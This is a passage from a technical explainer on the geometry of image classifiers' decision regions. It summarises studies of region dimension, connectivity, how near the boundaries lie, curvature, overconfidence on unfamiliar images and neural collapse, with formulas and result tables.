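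A region can fill a tiny fraction of the large cube without being thin in any direction. A smaller cube with sides 0.9 times as long extends almost as far in all 3,072 directions, but it fills only 0.9 to the power of 3,072, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the large cube, because each direction multiplies the volume by another 0.9.

The ten class regions of a CIFAR-10 network divide the volume of input space among them, but each can still have a dimension above 3,000, and Fort and colleagues found that all ten do. We therefore cannot infer from these dimensions how likely a random image is to get a given label, or whether one class takes up most of the space.

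### Paths between images of the same class

Dimension also doesn't tell us whether a region is in one piece. It might consist of thousands of separate pieces, each containing a few training images, with fooling images in other pieces. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, by trying to connect images with the same label.

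Their program first checks the label at sampled points along the straight line between the two images. If the line leaves the region, the program takes the midpoint and, if its label is wrong, changes it as little as possible until the label is right. It then repeats this process on each half of the path until every sampled point has the right label.

The team tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. One image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The other was either another ordinary photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else changed slightly so that the network gave it that label, or random noise changed in the same way. The program found a path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight. At least for this network, noise labeled "puma" is connected to a photograph of a puma through images that are all labeled "puma".

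However, the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two photographs from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not. This may help explain why the match to a class often dropped partway through when Gupta and colleagues blended dotted images into photographs, though the two tests used different models.

### Loops and holes

A region in one piece can still have a hole. Any two points on a flat washer can be joined by a path, but a rubber band around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the washer. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point within the region, or equivalently if some surface inside the region fills the loop. High-dimensional regions can have holes too. Removing a line from three-dimensional space, or a flat 3,070-dimensional space from a 3,072-dimensional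 one, leaves a region where loops around the missing part cannot shrink to a point.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the path search to loops. They took four images with the same label, joined them into a loop with four paths of the kind Fawzi and colleagues used, and tried to fill the loop with a surface. The surface starts as a single patch that blends the four corner images. The program checks the label at a grid of points on the patch. If any label is wrong, it divides the patch into four smaller ones. If a new corner has the wrong label, the program changes that point slightly to correct the label.

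A patch passes if all its grid points have the right label. It also passes, with no check of its interior, if its corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of each other, measured as a root-mean-square average over all the colour values. If patches still fail after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved.

The team tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on six networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The program filled all 6,000 loops, and none took more than ten rounds. For Swin-T, 41.5% of the loops passed with the first patch and the average was 4,462 patches, compared with 6.5% and 24,248 patches for DenseNet-121.

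Because a test that every loop passes might be unable to detect holes, Swaminathan and Akgün tried it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was shaped like a washer in two of its 3,072 dimensions and unlimited in the others. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the loop around it remained unresolved, with 14,732 patches still failing at the last round, while a loop beside the hole passed with one patch. The program also detected holes with a radius of half a grey level but missed those of a quarter or less.

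The team also compared trained networks with random-weight networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. In two trained networks, the program filled all 2,000 loops. An untrained network gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, so there were no different regions to compare. The team corrected for this by subtracting from each logit its average over the test images. In two random networks adjusted this way, the program filled 877 of 1,520 loops. The other 643 do not necessarily surround holes, since the program might have filled them with more rounds. The adjustment also changes the regions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training. But the result shows that the method does not fill every loop in every network.

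The 6,000 successes are good evidence against large holes near ordinary photographs, but they do not rule out small ones. When the team rechecked two of the surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong label, all inside patches that had passed because of their size. The tolerance of half a grey level is also less strict than it sounds, because in a 224 × 224 image it allows one colour value of one pixel to change by about 194 levels if everything else stays the same. At coarser and finer settings, the program failed to repair some points in a total of 13 out of 588 attempts.

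As in the slices, points on these surfaces can have colour values outside the valid range. A loop might therefore have a filling when colour values are unbounded, but none made only of displayable images. All the corners were images from the standard test set, so the experiment did not test loops through static or other fooling images.

### How far a region reaches from one photograph

Fawzi and colleagues' paths connect images that already have the same label. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started with a photograph of one thing, such as a goose. They tried to move it towards a photograph of something else, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high.

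At each step, the program computes the difference Δx between the terrier photograph and the current image. It also computes the gradient g, the direction in which the training loss for "goose" rises fastest. Moving along g would lower the confidence, so the program removes that part of the difference:

step = η × (Δx − ((Δx · g) / |g|²) g),

where η sets the length of the step. It then adds a small push in the direction that raises the confidence, to make up for losses where the region's edge curves. It stops if the confidence falls too far below that of the goose photograph.

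In two dimensions, this would often get stuck. If Δx were (3, 4) and g pointed along the first axis, the program could only move by (0, 4) and would never close the gap of 3. In 150,528 dimensions, removing one direction usually leaves almost all of the difference. The gradient changes along the way, so over a long path the program must avoid more than one direction. But a ReLU network is linear within each flat-sided piece of input space, so the gradient of each output before the softmax is constant there. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a path through n such pieces typically leaves about D − n directions that keep a given output the same in all of them. If n is small compared with D, most directions remain available.

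The team used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as starting points, with five targets for each. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. In adversarial training, engineers make adversarial examples while the network is learning and train it to label them correctly. The table gives the average difference between the final image and its target (converted here to grey levels from 0 to 255) and the average confidence in the original class.

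| Network | Difference from target | Confidence at the start | Along the straight line | Across the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the program could start from an image of a goose and reach one that looks just like the terrier, while the network still classified it as a goose with nearly full confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the two images, although the program had not followed that line. Confidence fell rapidly just beyond the final image, so such images lie near the edge of the high-confidence region.

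Since this worked for nearly any target, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as containing a star, with the photograph at the centre and an arm towards images of every other class. The last column of the table gives an idea of how much of the region lies between the arms, using triangles with the photograph at one corner and two of the final images at the others. For the ordinary ResNet-50, about half of the points in these triangles had nearly the same confidence as the photograph, and their average confidence was only 0.56, so the arms are partly separate. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 79% of the points came within 0.1 of the photograph's confidence, so much more of the space between the arms belongs to the region.

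A near-copy of a terrier photograph that the network labels "goose" is a kind of adversarial example. Standard methods make one more quickly by changing the photograph directly until the label becomes "goose". For 1,000 images made this way, the team measured confidence in the new class along the straight line from each one to an ordinary photograph of that class. The median confidence was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. Fawzi and colleagues did connect such pairs, but they allowed the paths to bend and checked only the label, not the confidence. Whether two images seem to belong to one region can thus depend on how each was made and on whether the test requires a straight line or high confidence.

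### How close the boundary comes

If an arm of the goose region ends two grey levels from a photograph of a terrier, the photograph must be close to the edge of its own region. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from an image to the edge of its region in many directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

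For each image, their program searches for the smallest change that gives it another label. It then searches for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. It keeps all colour values within the valid range during the search. Earlier studies often ignored the range while searching and cut off excess values afterwards, but Paiton and colleagues showed that the directions are then no longer at right angles.

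The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after a change of a given length, in either the nearest direction or the tenth. Length is ordinary distance in input space, with colour values rescaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, shifts each one by about 1.2 grey levels.

| Length of change | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
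|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the ordinary network, the program found 50 directions from every image that led across the class boundary. The typical distance to the boundary was only about 0.1 in the nearest direction, and a change of 0.25 in the tenth was still enough to cross it for most images. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and even the changes in the fiftieth were hardly visible. With adversarial training, the typical nearest distance was between 0.5 and 1, and the changes became noticeable at around the twentieth direction. A much larger and more accurate pair of networks gave similar results, and the training method made far more difference than the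 choice of network.

The boundary might still be farther away between the 50 directions, so the team also tested 100 random mixtures of them for each image. The boundary was usually not much farther away along these mixtures, but in a few cases it was much farther. However, the team excluded mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the valid range of colours, which makes the boundary look closer on average. In some of the ordinary network's subspaces, the team excluded as many as 60% of the mixtures.

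### How the boundary bends

A single flat boundary could not produce these results, because the shortest path to it is perpendicular, and any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, an image's class has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If all nine were flat, an exact search could find at most nine directions at right angles to one another that reach them. The program found 50, so the boundaries must curve, unless small errors in the search account for the extra directions.

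Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1, and a straight line has none. A 3,071-dimensional boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the image and negative where it bows away. They measured it for 50 images, in ten directions each. They trained their networks with a smooth function in place of ReLU because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, which makes curvature hard to define.

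Every boundary point examined had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary bent more in the directions where it was closest to the image than in random directions. In the ordinary network, it bowed away from the image on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues measured the class boundary's curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two older networks. They found the boundary almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, many of which were the same for different images. This is compatible with the boundary being close in 50 directions out of 3,072, or fewer than 2%.

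Paiton and colleagues, however, criticise several earlier formulas for curvature. One of them uses the expression I − gg^T, where I is the identity matrix and g is the gradient of the difference between two logits. The expression should remove the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the boundary, but it does so only if g has length 1. If g has length 2, it multiplies that part by 1 − 4 = −3 instead of by zero. Paiton and colleagues derived their own formula and checked it on simple surfaces with known curvature.

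Fawzi and colleagues print the same uncorrected expression. If their program followed it, the error involved only one of 3,072 directions, so it can't have made a strongly curved boundary look flat in most directions. But it could have distorted their average curvature. They also report that average inconsistently, describing it as negative near ordinary images in the text but listing 94% to 97% of the points as positive in a table. The newer measurements agree with the text.

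### Large regions with nearby boundaries

In a space with many dimensions, a class region can easily be vast and in one piece while its boundary runs close to ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and a single flat boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each class fills an infinite half of the space, in one piece and without holes. A photograph can still lie 0.1 from the boundary, because its distance in one direction doesn't limit how far the region extends in the other 3,071.

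Such a photograph would also seem safe in most tests. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and typically only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length points across it. Random noise would therefore need a length of about 5.5 to reach the other class. Noise of that length changes each colour value by about 25 grey levels, which is plainly visible. In a random slice of d dimensions, the nearest crossing is typically at a distance of 0.1 × √(3,072/d), or about 0.8 for d = 50. A search through slices of a few dozen dimensions can therefore find other classes nearby, which may partly explain why Fort and colleagues measured such high dimensions.

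With more than two classes and bent boundaries, the regions can interlock like two combs pushed into each other from opposite sides. Each comb is in one piece and has no holes, but every point on a tooth is close to the other comb. The arms found by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which lead from one photograph to near-copies of many others, suggest a similar shape, but nobody has mapped enough of a real region to know how similar it is.

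In the loop experiments, Swaminathan and Akgün measured how far their program had moved the points on three of the surfaces, two of which had more than 10,000 repairs. The largest move was about a twentieth of a grey level, so where those surfaces entered another class, the right class was extremely close by. This closeness makes it easy to repair a path or fill a loop, and it also allows a tiny change to give a photograph the wrong label.

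The short distance between images and the boundary also limits what the loop test can establish. Half of the images that Paiton and colleagues tested were within about 0.1 of the boundary, or 0.46 grey levels on the loop test's scale. The networks were different, but if the distances are similar, patches that pass at half a grey level are about as large as the gap between a typical photograph and the nearest other class. A thin arm of that class could pass through such a patch without touching any of its corners.

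## Does confidence fall as images move away from the training data?

In the three-class example above, confidence kept rising as the feature point moved outwards, well beyond the training images. Two results about trained networks differ on whether this happens because they concern different ways of moving away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes many networks almost certain of its class. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that networks usually become less confident as images become less familiar.

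### Scaling an image up

The theorem concerns ReLU networks. These networks divide input space into flat-sided pieces, called polytopes, and within each piece the logits are affine functions of the pixels (weighted sums plus a constant). Each piece corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of pieces is finite. The logits are still affine on finitely many pieces when the network has convolutions, skip connections or the usual forms of pooling.

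Scaling an image x by a factor a multiplies every pixel value by a. As a increases from zero, the image moves through input space along a ray that starts at the all-black image and passes through x. Each piece is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a piece cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many pieces, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

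In this last piece, the logit of class k is

z_k(ax) = a (v_k · x) + c_k,

where v_k holds one slope per pixel and c_k is a constant. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its softmax probability is

p_k = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ k of exp(−a (v_k − v_j) · x + c_j − c_k)).

Every (v_k − v_j) · x is positive, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as a grows, and p_k tends to 1. For example, with two classes whose logits differ by 0.5a, the confidence is 0.62 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 10 and 0.99995 at a = 20.

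The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any piece, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Even then, the result holds only for "almost any" x, because two classes can tie for the largest v_k · x in a few exceptional directions. The toy network for two-pixel images has such a direction. Brightening an image with two equal pixels leaves its feature, |x − y|, at zero and its confidence unchanged. The image (60, 20) has a feature of 40 and the label "plain", but tripling both values gives a feature of 120 and the label "edge". Between the two, the confidence falls until the classes tie and then rises. The theorem describes only where the ray ends up, and the label and confidence can change several times on the way.

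Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all logits by a fixed number before the softmax. The effect still occurs, but at a larger a. If the number is 10, the gap in the example reaches the same size at a = 100 instead of a = 10.

Softmax alone doesn't cause the problem, as Hein and colleagues showed with radial-basis networks. These compute each logit from the distances between the input and the N training images x_1 to x_N:

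z_k(x) = α_k1 exp(−γ |x − x_1|²) + … + α_kN exp(−γ |x − x_N|²).

Far from all training images, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. The paper also gives a distance at which this happens. Let α be the largest sum of absolute differences between two classes' weights. With ten classes, α = 100 and γ = 1, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is at least 2.64 from every training image. This drop in confidence may be desirable, but it depends on distance in input space, which is a poor guide to how similar two images look.

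### The limit set by pixel values

A pixel value can't exceed 255, so if a photograph has a pixel value of 100, scaling the photograph by more than 2.55 produces something that no screen can show. Hein and colleagues note that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

They also tested whether networks stay confident when scaled images are brought back into the valid pixel range. They scaled 10,000 images of uniform random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about each. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then lowered all pixel values above the maximum to the maximum, and the networks were still more than 95% confident about 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the training set. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of an image's values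 at full brightness. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because the clipped images no longer lie on the ray, but it shows that scaling can lead to confident predictions for valid images too.

### Training on noise

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues proposed adding a second term to the training loss. Half of the images in each batch are noise, some random and some made by shuffling the pixels of training images, with some blurring. For these images, the added term is the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is lowest when all classes get the same probability. A stronger version changes the pixel values of each noise image by up to 0.3 of the full range (about 77 grey levels), searching for the version on which the network is most confident. It then trains the network to be unsure about that version.

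The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains objects from other classes. "Searched noise" is noise that the team altered to raise the confidence, within the same limit of 0.3.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
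| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Searched noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy. The error rate was 8.87% for the first two networks and 8.44% for the third. Training on plain noise lowered confidence on noise to its minimum, but a search near the noise still found images that the network classified with almost full confidence. Training on images found by such a search removed most of this excess confidence. It also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which the network had not seen in training. Neither kind of training helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data much more than noise does.

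As the theorem predicts, scaling still worked on the third network, though the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After clipping, the network was more than 95% confident about only 3.4% of the images. The same training was less effective on SVHN, where the figure was 50.2%.

### Changing the last layer

Other remedies change how the network turns features into probabilities. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the weights of the readout as uncertain. Instead of one fixed value per weight, they use a bell curve of plausible values and average the predictions over it. For two classes, the confidence is approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), with

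z = (μ · h) / √(1 + (π/8) h · Σh).

Here h is the list of features, μ is the list of average weights, and Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights. When the features grow, the top and bottom of the fraction grow in proportion, so z levels off. Suppose there is only one feature, with value a, and its weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The confidence is then 0.62 at a = 1, as in the earlier example, but only 0.82 at a = 10, and it never exceeds 0.84. The label doesn't change, because z has the same sign as μ · h.

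The proof covers two classes, although the paper also reports experiments with more. Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers the limit further, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary images, so engineers can't simply maximize the uncertainty.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra class for unfamiliar images, as Nguyen and colleagues did for fooling images. The logit of an ordinary extra class grows in proportion to the features, as the other logits do, so it isn't guaranteed to be the largest far from the training data. Rashid and colleagues square the features in the extra class's logit and allow only positive weights on them, so this logit eventually exceeds all the others as the features grow.

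They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using two sets of unfamiliar images. The first was random noise multiplied by 10,000. The second was a mix of valid images: photographs from other collections, pictures of clothes and two kinds of noise. For each method, they set a threshold that 95% of ordinary test images pass. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over five training runs.

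| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Bell curves fitted to the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The average of 20.0% has an error bar of 20 points, which is what one would get if the ordinary extra class failed completely in one of the five runs and worked perfectly in the other four. Squaring the features removed this element of chance. On valid images, though, the two kinds of extra class did about equally well. The last method also passed the far-away test perfectly, yet it let through more than a third of the valid images. A guarantee about the far end of a ray is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method handles images that a camera or a computer could produce. (The two extra-class methods also had an advantage in this comparison, because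 they trained on 300,000 additional images from outside CIFAR-10.)

### Layer normalisation in newer networks

Many newer image classifiers, including vision transformers, are not purely piecewise affine. They use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer for each image so that they have a fixed mean and spread. Rashid and colleagues point out that these normalised numbers and the logits stay bounded however large the input becomes. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, does not bound them, because it rescales by constants computed from the training images, so a very large input remains large.

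Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed an idealised trained network with infinitely wide layers, averaging its output over random starting weights. They proved that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for any training set, however far the input moves from the training data. Without layer normalisation, the average grows without limit for some training sets. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights can fit the data equally well and still allow outputs of any size.

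The team also trained small networks, with two layers of 128 units, to reproduce a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the outputs of networks without normalisation continued in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with normalisation soon levelled off.

Another change in newer networks, replacing ReLU with smooth functions, seems to offer less protection. GELU, a common choice, is close to zero for very negative inputs and grows steadily for large positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) report in *Exactness at Inference* that a trained GELU network diverged on both sides of its training data. This is likely because some units have negative weights on the input, so they become active as the input becomes more negative.

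Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. If one of ten logits is 10 higher than each of the others, the confidence is 0.9996. Vision transformers contain layer normalisation, yet in the fooling tests of 2025, ViT-B/16 assigned higher confidence to evolved static than AlexNet or ResNet-50 did. Ziomek and colleagues studied networks that predict quantities rather than classes, so their result doesn't show how confident a vision transformer is, on average, about unfamiliar photographs.

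### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang and colleagues studied how a network's predictions change, on average, as images become less like the training data. They compared each prediction with the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, so ten equally common classes would each get 0.1.

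The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some of the unfamiliar images were artificially altered, for example with noise or blur. Others were natural variants, such as sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, or skin photographs from another country. The image networks were ResNets and VGGs, which were already several years old.

To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, the team trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets were indistinguishable, and 1 means that the classifier separated them perfectly. They measured how far each prediction p was from the constant guess q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

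D = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K).

With ten equally common classes, D is about 2.3 for a completely confident prediction and 0 for an even split. Across the datasets, D tended to fall as the unfamiliarity score rose. The same trend appeared in networks that predict quantities instead of classes.

This drift can also leave a network confident. If 90% of the training images showed dogs, the best constant guess would be "dog" with 90% probability, and the network's predictions would drift towards that. Most of the unfamiliar images in the experiments showed objects from the training classes, drawn or photographed differently, so the results are weaker evidence about images that belong to none of the classes, such as liver scans.

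The best constant guess depends on the loss, and Kang and colleagues made use of this. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As the images became less familiar, these networks declined more often, whereas a standard classifier almost never did. The comparison favours the new method, since one could also let a standard classifier decline whenever its confidence is below 0.8, where the expected reward for naming a class is negative.

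### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how the network's layers process features. Training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to some combinations of features and weakly to others. For example, a layer might compute 2 × (first feature) + 1 and ignore the second feature. The vectors (5, 1) and (1, 5) have the same length, but the layer outputs 11 for the first and 3 for the second. The constant 1 makes up one eleventh of the first output and a third of the second.

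If unfamiliar images produce more lists like (1, 5), their signal weakens at each such layer, and the constants make up a growing share of the result. In the three-class example, the feature point would move towards the origin, where each class has a probability of one third. These equal probabilities are also the best constant guess if the classes are equally common.

The team checked the steps of this explanation on a small network for digits and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. As they changed the images more, a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights responded most strongly. In the later layers, the product of weights and features also shrank. When they replaced the signal entering one of the last layers with zeros, leaving only the constants, the network's output was close to the best constant guess.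 They found similar patterns in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

Another type of network predicted both a value and the uncertainty of that value, and the predicted uncertainty increased as the images became less familiar. This is evidence against the idea that classifiers become less confident on unfamiliar images simply because their outputs become smaller.

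The mathematical support is more limited. For simplified ReLU networks, Kang and colleagues showed that training favours weights that respond to very few directions, nearly a single one per layer in very deep and wide networks. Features outside these directions then produce small outputs. The proof does not establish that unfamiliar images usually have such features, which remains a hypothesis. The theory also assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, so it does not cover images scaled up without limit.

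### Exceptions to the drift

The paper reports two cases where predictions did not drift toward the constant guess. In one, adversarial examples made from MNIST digits produced predictions farther from the constant guess than ordinary digits did, and larger features at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the procedure for making these images aligns the features with the weights, which would reverse the usual shrinking of the features.

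The other exception, which did not involve a search, came from networks that estimated people's ages from photographs. They behaved as expected when the team blurred the faces. But when the team added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The networks estimated higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because they had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore strengthen a feature that the network relies on, even if nobody designed the image to do so.

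### Averages and exceptions in the same network

The length of the feature vector could explain both results. If the vector's direction stays the same and the biases are small, a longer vector gives higher confidence. Scaling an image far enough usually makes its vector longer, and most unfamiliar images have shorter vectors than familiar ones.

The average confidence of Hein and colleagues' digit classifier was 0.991 for digits, 0.821 for handwritten letters, 0.654 for pictures of clothes, 0.492 for grey photographs of objects and animals, and 0.463 for noise. These figures describe typical images of each kind. When the team searched near the noise images for ones that the classifier would label with high confidence, they found images with an average confidence of 1.000.

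A random sample can easily miss rare images that get high confidence without resembling any class. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images. They tested more than 100 million of these at random. The images with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but had features resembling the digits. However, the sample covered only about one in 18 million billion of the possible images. Even if a billion images without such features got high confidence, the sample would almost certainly have missed them all.

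### How useful confidence is as a warning

Pearce and colleagues asked why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images as well as it does. The usual measure of detection is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%, and earlier studies had found between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

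They identified two causes. First, deep networks discard most information that doesn't help separate the training classes, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weak features or unusual combinations of them. Second, the rows of a trained network's readout weights tend to have similar lengths and point in evenly spread directions, like the three arrows 120 degrees apart in the earlier example. This leaves a larger zone of low confidence between the classes.

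To test the second cause, the team fixed the readout weights in various arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three kinds of digit. All the networks classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread readout weights, or readout weights that could change during training, were good at recognising pictures of clothes as unfamiliar. We therefore can't predict a network's confidence on unfamiliar images from its accuracy on familiar ones.

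The paper combines both causes in a simplified formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|h| (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where |h| is the length of the feature list and θ the angle between it and the nearest row of weights. With three classes and θ = 0, this is the formula 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−1.5r)) from the three-class example. It is less accurate near a boundary, because it assumes that the features are equally far from all the other classes. For a point of length 2 on the boundary between two of the three classes, it gives 0.79, but the true value is 0.49, since the two classes tie.

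Finally, Pearce and colleagues estimated why confidence sometimes fails to identify unfamiliar images. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five small image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Softmax-based detection scored 88.4% on average. A second detector, which checked whether an image's features fell within the clusters formed by the training images, scored 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference mainly to unfamiliar images whose features fall outside the clusters but still receive high confidence, like the point (10, 0) in the earlier example. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, the gap between the second detector and a perfect score, to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of training images.

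The losses behind these averages varied widely between datasets. For networks trained on pictures of clothes, high confidence outside the clusters caused a loss of 9.7 points and overlap a loss of only 1.5. For CIFAR-100, high confidence caused a loss of 2.0 points and overlap 17.5. The overlap figures also include any errors made by the second detector, which may have represented the clusters imperfectly.

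Overlap almost disappeared in another test, which used a network trained first on ImageNet and then on a smaller collection. The second detector scored close to 100% on all five collections. But these were satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which are easy to tell apart, so the additional training may not be the only reason for the improvement.

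## Where do unfamiliar images land in feature space?

The second detector that Pearce and colleagues used checks whether an image's features fall within the training clusters. Such a detector works only if the features of unfamiliar images fall outside those clusters. Ordinary training arranges the features of the known classes very regularly, but it does nothing to keep the features of unfamiliar images out of the clusters.

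### How training arranges the known classes

A network can keep training after it classifies every training image correctly, because the loss still falls as its confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and beyond. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the features in this late phase. They found that the features approach a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

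- The features of all training images in a class draw together until they nearly coincide with the class mean, the average of their feature lists.
- The class means, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and point in directions as far apart as possible.
- Each class's row of weights in the readout comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network's label becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

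The angle between the class means follows from the symmetry. Scale the K means to length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum, K + K(K − 1)c, is also zero. This gives

c = −1/(K − 1).

For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, as in the three-class example. For ten classes it is about 96 degrees, and for 1,000 it is just over 90 degrees.

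Real networks reach this arrangement only approximately. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, with signs of it before the network classifies all its training images correctly. Collapse also applies mainly to the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), the features of an 18-layer ResNet did not collapse in the same way for CIFAR-10 test images, and in several settings, networks with more collapse on the training images did worse on new ones. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) found that the cosine between a training image's features and the nearest class mean averaged 0.958 in another ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. Complete collapse would give a cosine of 1. Abrahao describes the collapse as weaker for CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet.

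Even a complete collapse would not determine where the features of a liver scan lie, because the four properties describe only the training images, the class means and the readout. The nearest-mean rule applies to every point in feature space, but the nearest mean can still be far away.

Suppose a collapsed network contains a unit that responds only to purple stripes, and no training image has any. The unit outputs zero for every training image, so its connections to later layers don't affect the training images' features or loss. Those connections could send a purple-striped image almost anywhere in feature space. A penalty on large weights would tend to weaken those connections, but no training image would correct them.

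### Used and ignored directions

Any list of features can be split into two parts,

h = h_used + h_ignored, with W h_ignored = 0.

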